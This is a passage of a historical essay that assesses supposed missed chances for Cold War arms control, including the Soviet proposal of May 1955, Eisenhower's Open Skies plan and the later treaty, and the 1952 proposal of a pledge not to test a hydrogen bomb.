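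The Soviet government explained its reluctance in a separate part of the proposal. It argued that states did not trust each other enough to open the industries on which their security depended, and that a treaty that supposedly allowed this "would create a false sense of security". It then conceded, as Western delegates had been saying for years, that a government could evade any international control and make atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret. The next day, Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Soviet Union's allies in Warsaw that it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control".

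This was a remarkable admission by the Soviet government, and it ended the old demand for a ban without inspection. It also undermined the rest of the programme, which still called for abolishing all nuclear weapons within two years. Moscow was asking other governments to sign a ban that, by its own account, nobody could verify.

The Soviet proposal tried to get around the inspection problem by building trust first. It opened with a list of Cold War disputes that the powers should settle to make broad disarmament possible. The posts at ports and railway junctions were also meant to build trust, since an army preparing to invade has to move through such places. Clemens and Griffiths think Moscow expected the better climate either to make full inspection acceptable or, more likely, to make it seem unnecessary.

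The test ban was also new, as no great power had proposed one before. The Soviet text put it under an international commission, although Moscow later decided that a ban needed no special machinery. Eisenhower had decided in June 1954 that, for the time being, the United States should not agree to stop testing.

Other clauses would have been hard for any Western government to accept. All overseas bases were to close in 1956 and 1957, so Europe would have faced the Soviet army without American bases. The proposal left many of the vital details to a world conference early in 1956. The Security Council would decide how to punish violations, and each great power still had the veto there that Baruch had tried to remove.

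### From a warm welcome to a reservation

Western delegates publicly welcomed the offer. On the day it was made, Jules Moch of France said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". James Wadsworth of the United States was pleased that the Soviet Union had accepted so many Western ideas, and the British and Canadian delegates spoke of an advance. But eight days after the offer, the Western majority adjourned the talks until after the Geneva summit. The Soviet delegation protested that the subcommittee should keep working to prepare for an agreement at the summit.

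The offer caused some embarrassment in Washington because Moscow had accepted terms that the Americans had never quite adopted. The United States and Canada had withheld approval of the Anglo-French compromise on nuclear timing until they saw the Soviet response. At the National Security Council on 19 May, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the Soviets had moved a long way towards the British and French without realising that "a very wide gap" separated those two governments from the American one. President Eisenhower did not know what the gap was, and Harold Stassen, whom he had appointed in March to work out a disarmament policy, had to explain it. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the council's records, describes this exchange. Stassen's first report reached the council a week after the meeting, and the council was still considering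 his follow-up at the end of June, as the list of secret papers in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* shows.

At Geneva in July, Bulganin offered a softer version of the proposal. He dropped the list of political disputes, the closing of bases, the two-year timetable and the passage on hidden weapons. He also added a ceiling of 150,000 to 200,000 men for the forces of smaller states, while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. The Western leaders replied only that fixed control posts could not protect against surprise attack. None of them mentioned the positions their own delegates had argued for that spring. Each presented his own control scheme, and Eisenhower's was Open Skies.

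When the subcommittee met again at the end of August, Moscow radio said the Soviet Union now expected Western concessions because it had accepted the British and French plan for phased cuts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*. On 6 September Stassen instead announced the American reservation. The Western delegates kept supporting the control schemes from Geneva and asked for more research on the inspection difficulties that Moscow had described in May. In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to tell the subcommittee to give priority to aerial inspection, Bulganin's control posts and whatever disarmament the powers could safeguard. The resolution did not mention the May programme.

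### Did Washington want an agreement?

Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician and lifelong campaigner for disarmament, saw May 1955 as a moment of hope. Evangelista calls Noel-Baker's book *The Arms Race* (1958) the classic account of the talks. Noel-Baker could quote the delegates because the UN published the subcommittee's records, but he could not read what their superiors were writing. Thirty years later Evangelista could read some of it, including a memorandum on disarmament that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent to Eisenhower on 28 June 1955. Officials refused in 1982 to release much of the memorandum, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989.

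Using papers like this, Evangelista accepted half of Noel-Baker's case, that the two sides were close on the main terms by May 1955. But he concluded that the United States did not want an agreement, which is why he calls the talks a Deadlock.

Spyros Blavoukos and Dimitris Bourantonis are more sceptical. In *Calling the bluff of the Western powers* (Cold War History, 2014), an article on the talks of 1954–55, they argue from British and American archives that the two sides never came close to a settlement. They say that the Western governments, at least, were hesitant to commit to any actual disarmament. They read the British tactics of early 1955 as a test of Soviet sincerity, and disagree with historians who saw them as concessions made to reach agreement.

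Blavoukos and Bourantonis disagree with Evangelista less than it seems. He compares the texts, which were close on several points, while they compare what the governments were prepared to do. A Soviet draft can closely match a Western one that Western governments would rather not carry out. All three describe the West as unwilling to sign. British and American files are much weaker evidence of what the Soviet government was prepared to do, and Blavoukos and Bourantonis seem to allow for that by writing "at least".

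Bowen disagrees about the cause. Bowen's dissertation is about costly signals, acts that would require too much sacrifice or risk from an insincere government, and Bowen argues that the May proposal was one. The Soviet Union had the larger army and was behind in nuclear weapons, so a nuclear ban alone would have suited it well. But it also offered to cut its army, which was its main advantage. In Bowen's view, the Americans misread a sincere offer because Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had fixed ideas about Soviet aims and gradually persuaded Eisenhower to share them.

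Whatever the reason for its refusal, I doubt the Soviet proposal required much sacrifice from Moscow. Bowen classes it as a signal that ties a government's hands, meaning that the government faces a penalty if it later breaks its word. But nobody accepted the offer, so Moscow had no commitment to break. Withdrawing troops requires a sacrifice on the day they leave, whereas a proposal requires little until the other side accepts.

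The reason for the refusal matters more, because it determines whether this was a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which mistrust prevented a deal, or a Deadlock, in which no amount of trust would have produced one. The records Bowen quotes suggest that the reason differed from one official to the next.

- Dulles did not think the Soviet wish to cut arms was fake. He told the council that Moscow was seeking "some limitation on the arms race, some easing of the armaments burden". What he distrusted was its larger purpose. He also said of that year's negotiations with the Communists that the United States had not wanted them, and had joined only to win its allies' consent to German rearmament. An honest Soviet Union would still have been asking him for something he did not want to give.
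- Radford held that a continued arms race was the least risky course, and that the United States should negotiate only if it stood to gain more than the Soviets did. He also asked for proof of a real change in Soviet aims, so in principle proof might have moved him, but his test for gains would have ruled out almost any treaty that Moscow could sign.
- Eisenhower said in February 1955 that he would agree to abolish nuclear weapons, even without cuts in other arms, if someone could show him a "really foolproof system". This is how a player in a Prisoners' Dilemma thinks. He wanted the agreement and was afraid of being cheated.

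Three months after Eisenhower set that condition, the Soviet government announced that no foolproof inspection system could exist. Trusting Moscow's motives would not have created one. Bowen's account of a misreading therefore fits Eisenhower best, but even in his case it does not resolve the problem of inspection. Evangelista's Deadlock better describes the administration as a whole and the terms offered in May.

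### What Khrushchev told his own party

The best evidence on the Soviet side is a speech that Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, gave to a closed meeting of the Central Committee on 12 July 1955, six days before the Geneva summit opened. He spent most of the speech attacking the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, whom he accused of clinging to Stalin's policies. He raised arms control near the end, as another charge against Molotov.

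For years the Soviet Union had proposed that everyone cut their forces by a third. In *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word*, Khrushchev (1955) objected that if the Soviet Union had six million soldiers and the other side had three million, the cut would leave them with four million and two million. "Who will make such an agreement?" he asked. Moscow had by then accepted the Western ceilings, which on the same figures would have required the Soviet Union to send home at least 4.5 million men and the United States at least 1.5 million, ending the Soviet lead of two to one.

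He then explained the change by saying that bad proposals had handed the West "trump cards", because the West could reject such proposals and make the Soviet Union look like the opponent of disarmament. The new approach, meant to take those cards away, would fix each country's forces according to its territory, population and other conditions. He said that the powers "must attain arms cuts to an appropriate level" and added, "Such a proposal permits us the possibility of taking the initiative."

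Bowen quotes this paragraph to show Khrushchev's new approach to arms control, but stops one sentence before the remark about the initiative. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, in *Cold War History*, quote that remark as an admission of what the proposal was for. The full paragraph supports both readings. In asking who would sign his own side's proposal, Khrushchev was thinking both about terms the other side could accept and about how a refusal would look.

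It is hard to choose between the two readings because a government that wanted no treaty would have made the same proposal as one that did, provided it was fairly sure of a refusal. Suppose that Moscow did not want the treaty and would have lost 3 on some scale if the West accepted, but would have gained 1 in world opinion if the West refused. If *p* is the chance that the West accepts, making the offer is worth (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 1 − 4*p*, which is positive when *p* is below a quarter.

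So it matters what Moscow expected. Bowen thinks Soviet leaders took the Anglo-French plan for the American position, which would have made a bluff dangerous. Dulles's remark about the "wide gap" fits this view. But Soviet historians later stressed that Washington had never approved the April compromise. If the Soviet delegation noticed this at the time, a refusal would have looked likely and the offer fairly safe.

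Khrushchev also said in the speech that the party's ruling Presidium had told Molotov to send the new arms control instructions to Yakov Malik, the Soviet delegate, but that Molotov had sent different ones. Molotov blamed a mistake in the coded telegram, and the Presidium gave him a warning. This suggests that the leadership cared about the wording, although a government may care just as much about the wording of propaganda. Khrushchev also had a strong reason to make Molotov look bad, because the speech was part of a power struggle between them.

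The other passage is about Austria, which Soviet troops had occupied since 1945. Khrushchev said he had asked Molotov whether he was for or against war, and argued that if Molotov was against it, the troops had to go, since Austria was useful only as a bridgehead for an attack. Five days after the May proposal, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that ended the occupation. This is better evidence of goodwill than anything in the disarmament programme, because the Soviet Union gave something up. But leaving Austria did not require Moscow to settle the hardest question, whether to let foreign inspectors into Soviet factories.

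In the arms control passage of the speech, Khrushchev talked about soldiers and did not mention inspectors, the nuclear ban or the test ban. The speech is fair evidence that he wanted smaller armies on both sides, and the Soviet Union did go on to cut its forces without a treaty, announcing a second round of reductions in May 1956. The speech does not show whether he would have accepted the controls that a nuclear treaty needed.

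### Refusing an offer and missing a chance

The West's refusal is well established. It adjourned the talks, ignored the Soviet programme at Geneva and then withdrew the positions that Moscow had accepted. This proves only that one of the parties did not want the agreement, though campaigners often treat it as proof that the West missed a chance. If Washington was in a Deadlock, meaning that it preferred continued arming to mutual disarmament, its leaders gave up nothing they wanted by refusing.

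American leaders may have been wrong about their own interests, but that is a different claim from saying that the diplomats bungled the negotiations. It implies that the United States should have wanted something else, and a historian who argues this has to imagine Dulles, Radford and much of the Pentagon holding different views before a treaty becomes possible.

The two sides also lacked workable terms. They still disagreed about what inspectors could see and who would decide when a stage was complete, and neither knew how to find a hidden bomb. Finished weapons are much easier to hide than a uranium mine, and by 1955 both powers had stocks of them. The May programme as it stood would have required each side to destroy its last weapons in reliance on a promise that the Soviet text itself described as impossible to check, so a treaty on those terms probably would not have lasted.

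A smaller bargain, without the nuclear ban and the closing of bases, is easier to defend. It would have combined force ceilings, some control posts and an end to nuclear tests. All of these were in the Soviet text, and Clemens and Griffiths see in it the beginnings of the piecemeal approach that Moscow openly adopted in March 1956. An outside observer could count divisions and detect most large tests without entering a weapons plant. But West Germany had joined NATO the day before the Soviet proposal, and the ceilings would soon have conflicted with its planned army. Eisenhower had already turned down a halt to testing. Nobody on the Western side drew up the smaller bargain, and the test ban came back in limited form in 1963.

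The West can fairly be blamed for never finding out whether the offer was real. The Soviet delegation wanted to go on talking in May, and a few more weeks in the subcommittee would have had little downside. The delegates could have asked whether Moscow would accept inspectors who chose their own sites, or whether it would accept the test ban by itself. The answers might have shown that the offer was not serious, but they would at least have given historians better evidence than one paragraph of a speech.

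### Four misread signals out of nine

Bowen's dissertation examines this episode as one of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, three for each of three kinds of signal.

| Kind of signal | Americans misread it | Americans read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | The proposal of 10 May 1955 | The SALT I and SALT II talks on limiting strategic weapons |
| Troop cuts | 1956 | 1960 and 1988 |
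| Calming relations | The Austrian treaty of 1955 and the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972 | The Helsinki Accords of 1975 |

The United States misread its rivals' goodwill in four of Bowen's nine cases, or 44%, but that percentage can't be used to estimate how often it does so in general. Bowen chose the cases to include both successes and failures, which is a good way to compare causes but not to measure frequency. If the Soviet Union had sent forty genuine signals during the Cold War and the Americans had misread only four, a researcher who picked those four and five of the others would still get 44%, although the true rate was 10%.

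The sample also leaves out Stalin's years, because Bowen judged the evidence on his intentions too thin, and it contains only signals that Bowen considers genuine. An official who has just received an offer needs to know how often an offer that looks like a trick turns out to be sincere, and working that out requires counting the empty offers too. If Washington dismissed thirty-six empty signals as well as four genuine ones, its suspicion was right nine times in ten, yet Bowen's table would look the same. Three of the four misread signals date from 1955 and 1956, when the same president and secretary of state were reading them, so they are closer to one misjudgement than to three separate ones.

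## Was Open Skies a missed chance or an offer made to be refused?

Ten weeks after the Soviet disarmament proposal of May 1955, Eisenhower made a proposal that involved no disarmament. At the Geneva summit on 21 July, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph all of their territory. The Soviet leaders refused. Half a dozen versions of the idea failed over the next five years, but in 1992 twenty-four governments signed a treaty that put a form of it into practice. Historians can therefore compare a refusal with a later acceptance, which they cannot do for the Baruch Plan.

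### Where the offer came from

In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, gathered a panel of experts at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), the panel thought the United States led the Soviet Union in most kinds of military power but might lose that lead within five years. They wanted a proposal that would show whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could start spending heavily to stay ahead. Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual inspection from the air. The panel left out arms limits because it wanted experience with inspection before anyone designed a treaty that relied on it.

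Dulles was the last of the president's main advisers to accept Open Skies, because he feared that the United States would make an offer for the sake of the moment and regret it later. He came round on the evening of 20 July because the idea promised "drama and substance" at no risk. That morning Eisenhower had told the British over breakfast that the United States would lose nothing, since the Russians already knew where American installations were. At lunch he asked Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and an old wartime comrade, whether inspectors could check large installations such as airfields. Zhukov agreed in principle, but Eisenhower had not mentioned aerial inspection. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, suspects that Eisenhower was manoeuvring the Soviets into rejecting something they had just favoured.

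### How the refusal developed

Bulganin, who was chairing on 21 July, said his government would study the proposal. Bohlen (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* that Khrushchev was "100 percent negative" afterwards. Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm what each side's intelligence service already knew in fragments, and would leave armaments unchanged or even let them grow. Zhukov now agreed with him.

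The later Soviet answers were less blunt but no more useful to Washington:

- On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so vast that either could hide anything from a camera. He also complained that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries.
- On 19 September he wrote to Eisenhower that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but that every state should take part and that the flights should cover American bases abroad.
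- In November Molotov said that Moscow would consider aerial photography in the "final stage" of a programme to cut arms and ban atomic weapons. Both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce such a ban, so that stage would never have come.
- At the end of December Khrushchev attacked the plan in a speech.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), written from the American side while the talks were still going on, attributes the hardening of the Soviet position to public opinion. According to the article, Moscow was polite at first because it feared the proposal would be popular around the world, and it could refuse more freely once Britain and France proved uneasy about inspection without disarmament.

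### Equal terms and unequal gains

Khrushchev's complaint about espionage had a sound basis. Anyone could already photograph 99% of the United States from a hired private plane, as the same magazine pointed out, while American aircraft could not fly far into the Soviet Union without being shot at. Under identical terms, the United States would therefore have gained much more new access than the Soviet Union.

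Suppose, as a toy example, that each country has 100 bases and factories worth finding. The Soviets already know 90 of the American ones, and the Americans know 20 of the Soviet ones. If both allow overflights, the Americans find 80 more and the Soviets 10. Count each discovery as one point gained by the finder and one lost by the other side, and give both governments 30 points for being less afraid of a surprise attack. The Americans come out 100 points ahead and the Soviets 40 behind. Their combined gain is 60, so an American concession that transferred between 40 and 100 points to the Soviets would have left both better off.

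McGeorge Bundy, a historian and former national security adviser to two presidents, found no evidence that anyone working on Open Skies had ever looked for such a concession. Boulden quotes his observation that the Americans thought none was needed, since any reliable agreement logically required inspection.

The Soviets would not negotiate on aerial inspection until the Americans settled on a ceiling for armed forces. They wanted 1.5 million men, the ceiling that the West had proposed and the Soviets had accepted in May. The Americans thought that a force of that size would oblige them to abandon or strip their overseas bases, so they offered 2.5 million, a cut of about 14%. In the summer of 1956 they also dropped their demand that flights come before any disarmament, and hinted that they would start by photographing a token part of the Soviet Union. The magazine judged that the same concession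 six months earlier would have brought the Americans very close to the Soviet position of the time. That position was still vague, though, since in March the Soviets had promised only to "consider the possibility" of aerial photographs at an unspecified stage.

### Trachtenberg's argument

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, an appendix to a book on the Cold War, that no amount of haggling could have produced an agreement that mattered. The argument has four steps.

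1. Eisenhower's defence policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first.
2. Such a strike made sense only if it left the Soviet Union unable to hit back on a massive scale. The United States therefore needed a large lead in nuclear strength, and needed to keep it for as long as possible.
3. The Soviet Union would never sign an agreement that fixed it in second place. It would insist on parity.
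4. No agreement could both preserve the American lead and give Moscow parity, so meaningful nuclear arms control was never within reach under Eisenhower.

Trachtenberg adds that the administration generally understood this, so it had little interest in making offers that Moscow might accept and instead proposed one-sided measures to satisfy world opinion. Eisenhower called Open Skies something "that we can do in our own advantage". For this and similar remarks, Trachtenberg gives one footnote citing several meetings, the latest in 1960, so some of the remarks may be hindsight. But Eisenhower was already thinking along these lines at the breakfast with the British, the day before he spoke.

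The four steps apply most directly to limits on weapons, and Open Skies would not have limited any. The argument applies to it only if photographs would have widened the American lead. They probably would have, because they would have shown American bombers where to aim. McDonnell, who thinks Eisenhower was sincere, also says the United States would have used the pictures for nuclear targeting. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, said he could mount a surprise attack on Russia however many Soviet planes were flying over his bases. If LeMay was right, Moscow would have given up its secrets and received no warning in return. In the toy calculation, the Soviet side then loses its 30 points for reassurance. If the American side loses them too, every gain for one government is a loss for the other, so no concession can leave both better off.

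Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong if it means that the two powers could not agree on any nuclear issue. Both stopped nuclear testing in November 1958, while Eisenhower was still president, although neither signed a treaty. McDonnell attributes the halt partly to disagreement among American experts about which side it would favour.

### Historians who take the policy more seriously

Trachtenberg calls a 1987 dissertation by Charles Appleby the best study of the subject, though Appleby takes Eisenhower's arms control policy much more seriously than Trachtenberg does. So does *U.S. Cold War Records on National Security Policy and Arms Control* by Patterson (1998), who compiled the State Department's documentary record of that policy. In Patterson's account, Eisenhower worried that the arms race would ruin the country's finances and supported disarmament over his advisers' resistance, but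 he did not like to get too far ahead of his cabinet and rarely followed through. Patterson also doubts that more effort would have achieved much, since the Soviet leaders may not have wanted to curb the arms race either. Trachtenberg's conclusion is similar, but Patterson has a far kinder view of the president.

Private records give some support to the view that the offer was sincere. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told the council a week after the summit that at the buffet he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if Khrushchev would accept his, and that Khrushchev "ran out" without replying. At the same meeting, Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt, and to wait at least a month before criticising Moscow for not accepting it. In August the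 Americans added the Soviet idea of ground posts to their own plan, as Eisenhower had offered.

The historian David Tal complicates both readings. In *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma* (2001), he argues that Eisenhower saw nuclear weapons as the best guarantee against a world war as long as the Soviet system did not change. Eisenhower could believe this and still sincerely want inspection, because inspection would make a surprise attack harder without requiring him to give up his weapons.

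### Made to be refused?

Within days, some journalists believed the offer was insincere. In the press round-up in Time's *Ike's Proposal*, the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that Eisenhower had put his plan forward "not to be accepted but to be rejected". The *Tribune* mocked this as an attempt to prove Soviet insincerity by demonstrating America's own, and thought Geneva had been a missed opportunity to expose Soviet duplicity. James Reston of the *New York Times* reported that other Western delegates gave the plan no chance. He added that it was illegal under American law and that Eisenhower had apparently not discussed it in any detail with the leaders of Congress. London's *News Chronicle* put its chances at almost nil, but believed the president meant every word.

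Even if the United States expected Moscow to refuse Open Skies, it had no reason to fear acceptance, because it would gain either way. Acceptance would give the Americans photographs of a country they could barely see into, while refusal would make Moscow look like the enemy of peace and give the Quantico panel its argument for more spending. Dulles liked the plan for this reason. On force levels, by contrast, the United States had been caught bluffing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had proposed the low ceilings of 1952 in the belief that the Communists would never agree, and was alarmed when they did in May 1955.

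So Eisenhower could sincerely hope the Soviets would accept while his advisers prepared to exploit a refusal. McDonnell similarly judges that Eisenhower would have stood by the offer but presented it in a way that favoured a quick propaganda win. However, the United States stood to gain whether or not the Soviets accepted, so the offer gave them no evidence of American intentions. Khrushchev would have needed to see the Americans give something up to judge those intentions.

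### Smaller zones

The Americans tried several times to make the plan easier to accept. Early in 1956 they suggested a trial area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations, but Gromyko objected that the proposal still included no disarmament. That November, during the crises in Hungary and Suez, Bulganin offered to consider aerial photography in Europe within 800 kilometres of the line between the two alliances, and by April 1957 both sides were drawing maps of possible inspection zones.

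A zone in central Europe partly solved the problem of unequal gains, because both alliances had large armies there, but the two sides disagreed over its boundaries. The American zone covered more of the Warsaw Pact than of NATO, and the Americans thought the Soviet one would make the division of Germany permanent. For the Far East, the Soviets proposed to open 7,129,000 square kilometres of their territory in exchange for 7,063,000 of American territory, but the Americans did not think the two areas contained equal numbers of bases. Even so, Boulden thinks this exchange brought an agreement on inspection within reach.

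Both sides later changed their positions. In August 1957 the Western powers proposed opening either all of North America and the Soviet Union or only the Arctic to inspection. They insisted on a European zone in either case and called the plan's provisions inseparable. Moscow called the proposal a trick. When the United States proposed an Arctic inspection zone in the Security Council in May 1958, ten of the eleven members voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

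The most serious attempt to offer Moscow something it might accept came from General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, who drew up a plan for limited inspection zones in central Europe and the Arctic. Tal (2008), in *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960*, sees in it a change in Eisenhower's policy, from an all-or-nothing approach to a readiness to make concessions that would suit the Soviets better. West Germany and France stopped the plan, but Tal thinks the new approach prepared the way for the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

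Norstad's proposal for a European zone is the best candidate for a missed chance, and America's allies blocked it. But the Soviets had tied their own offers of a European zone to troop cuts or a ban on nuclear weapons in central Europe, so they might not have accepted Norstad's version either.

### Spy planes, satellites and a treaty

Meanwhile, the Americans took the photographs without permission. The U-2, a spy plane that first flew in August 1955, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. Boulden finds no evidence that Eisenhower proposed Open Skies to give these flights legal cover. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and the summit planned for that month in Paris collapsed. In Paris, Eisenhower had announced another version of Open Skies, under which the United Nations would do the flying. He later told the American public that Khrushchev had known about the U-2 flights for years.

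By then, satellites were about to make the argument much less important. According to American Heritage, the two powers in effect accepted Open Skies without signing anything, by letting each other's satellites pass overhead.

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed Open Skies again, this time for all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Two rounds of talks failed, and Boulden, writing in 1990, expected the idea to fade away as it had before. *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (2014), Jones's short account of his own book on the treaty for The Page 99 Test, explains why the idea survived. American intelligence agencies had tried to reserve better sensors for themselves, and the Soviet military had obstructed real openness. Bush overruled his officials, but Gorbachev could not overcome resistance from his until their coup against him failed in August 1991 and the treaty's opponents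 lost their posts. Twenty-four states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992 (Bell and Wier, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2019), and it came into force in 2002.

| | Eisenhower's plan, 1955 | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the Soviet Union | 24 states at signing, later 34 |
| Flights | Unlimited | Limited by quota |
| Cameras | No agreed limit | Good enough to tell a tank from a truck |
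| Aircraft | The inspecting side's own | The observed state can insist on its own |
| Photographs | Belong to the side that takes them | Available to every member |
| Other ways of seeing inside | Few for the Americans, many for the Soviets | Satellites for both |

By early 2019 the treaty's members had made 1,426 flights, but their disputes were growing. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres, and closed a strip along the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as states. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and part of Alaska. McDonnell argues that cheating under Eisenhower's plan would have been easy to detect, because it would have meant refusing a flight. Members of the later treaty did notice Russia's restrictions, but this did not settle the dispute. The Heritage Foundation (2020)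 held that Russian violations gave the United States every right to leave, though it also listed reasons to stay. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced its withdrawal, effective 22 November. Critics objected, including Responsible Statecraft (2020), which expected the decision to damage America's credibility with its allies. Russia left in 2021.

### What the treaty proves about 1955

The treaty shows that governments can write workable rules for such flights and follow them for years. The technical work might have been manageable in the 1950s too. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, estimated that photographing either country would take six months. Walter Levison of Boston University estimated that fifty skilled interpreters could examine the 225,000 resulting pictures in thirty days, or 150 a day each.

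The 1992 treaty does not show that Moscow would have accepted such rules in 1955. Some of its provisions on aircraft and photographs partly meet demands the Soviets made at a 1958 conference on surprise attack, where they wanted each country to photograph its own territory and a joint centre to process the film. An American negotiator could have offered quotas, shared pictures and weaker cameras in 1955. But a camera that can tell a tank from a truck can also find an airfield, and Jones says that the Soviets refused mainly for fear of exposing how weak they were. By 1992 satellites had already found the airfields. If each side in the toy calculation already knows 90 of the other's 100 sites, the discoveries cancel out and both keep the 30 points for reassurance. Even then, a Soviet leader who favoured the treaty could not get it past his own military until a coup had failed.

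The return of Open Skies also weakens the claim that it was a missed opportunity in 1955, because a missed opportunity does not come back. At most the two powers lost time, probably less than the 37 years between the offer and the treaty, because satellites did much of the same work from the early 1960s. To argue that the gap mattered, a historian would have to show that photographs would have calmed the arms race in the late 1950s. Boulden notes that they might have done the opposite if one side had discovered that the other was further ahead than it thought.

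But the 1992 treaty revived only the name and method of Eisenhower's 1955 proposal. Eisenhower wanted to guard against a surprise attack by bombers, and ballistic missiles soon made that bargain obsolete. Levison compared finding a finished underground launch site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet. The 1992 treaty mainly gave European states without satellites a way to watch tanks and troops. The 1955 bargain did disappear for good within about five years, but it was also the version Moscow had the strongest reasons to refuse.

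## Do any other supposed lost chances hold up better?

In each of the three famous cases the talks broke down partly over inspection, so an agreement that each side could check from outside the other's territory should have had better prospects. Two other proposals that historians describe as lost chances come close to meeting that condition: a pledge not to test the hydrogen bomb, which some American scientists wanted in 1952, and a ban on missiles with several warheads, which the two powers discussed in 1970. Two more candidates are the Soviet offer of 1952 to reunify Germany and the complete ban on nuclear tests that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on in 1963.

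### A hydrogen bomb that nobody had tested

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission met under Oppenheimer to consider the hydrogen bomb. All of them hoped that nobody would develop it, and most wanted the United States to renounce it outright. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They said existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. McGeorge Bundy argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that their proposal was close to a thermonuclear test ban and that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". In a later book, he called it the "neglected alternative". According to a review of that book in the same magazine, Fermi and Rabi wanted to develop the bomb only if the attempt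 at agreement failed.

The pledge was easy to check. The Americans had detected the Soviet test of August 1949 without entering the Soviet Union, and nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without testing one. The pledge allowed theoretical work, since no agreement could have stopped it.

Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950 at a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and when everyone nodded he said there was no choice. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly from the options he was given, and blames the officials and advisers who never included the pledge.

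The idea came back in the spring of 1952, six months before the first test. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 6 May Vannevar Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush meant this as an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson of the State Department objected that an agreement without inspection would undermine the American case that inspection had to come first. Bush later pressed the idea on Acheson in private, but Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much support.

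The panel also wanted to postpone the test, due three days before the presidential election, so that the next president could decide. The State Department replied in September that it saw no necessary connection between the election and the panel's work, according to *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952). It warned against any step that might make the United States lose its "unusually favorable position" against the Soviet Union in the UN talks. The test took place on 1 November and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

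A postponement would probably have harmed the Americans little. The device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months, until May 1954, to turn it into a weapon. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* reports that the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and showed that it could build a full one in November 1955. If the Americans had waited a year, they would have had their weapon in May 1955, still six months before the second Soviet test. Nobody in Washington knew the Soviet dates in 1952, though. The physicist Herbert York later argued that even a much longer wait would have been safe, because the United States had so many more ordinary atomic bombs. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but not its politics, since an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have ruined a president who had held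 back alone.

The American test may even have helped the Soviet programme. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American tests gave other powers information they needed to copy the bomb. Soviet weapon designers denied this, saying they had not yet learned to analyse the fallout properly.

The claim is weak because nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government hesitated over its own hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin avoided compromise after Hiroshima because he feared it would look weak and invite more pressure. The pledge would also have locked in a large American lead. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had only just made enough plutonium for its third bomb, and a weapon hundreds of times more powerful was an obvious way to make up for small numbers. On the other hand, the pledge would have bound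 the United States as tightly as the Soviet Union, and it required no foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

The terms also needed to define a hydrogen bomb. The Americans had already set off a small thermonuclear reaction in May 1951, and the Soviet bomb of August 1953 drew part of its energy from fusion. Without a definition, either government could have tested such devices and denied breaking its word.

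Bundy is also an interested witness. In May 1952 the panel decided to ask him to be its executive secretary, as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952) records. The letter that went out with the panel's June minutes, now in the files of the CIA (1952), warned that the minutes made the discussions look more definite than they had been. Bundy does not say that Stalin would have accepted, only that nobody explored the idea. The historian Barton Bernstein, who reconstructed the episode in 1989, put a question mark in his title: *Crossing the Rubicon: A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?*

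### Stalin's offer on Germany

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet government sent the United States, Britain and France the outline of a peace treaty with Germany. The two German states would become one country, which could have an army for its own defence but could not join an alliance against any of its wartime enemies. All foreign troops would leave within a year, and Germany would give up the lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers. The note arrived while the Western governments were arranging to put West German soldiers into a European army.

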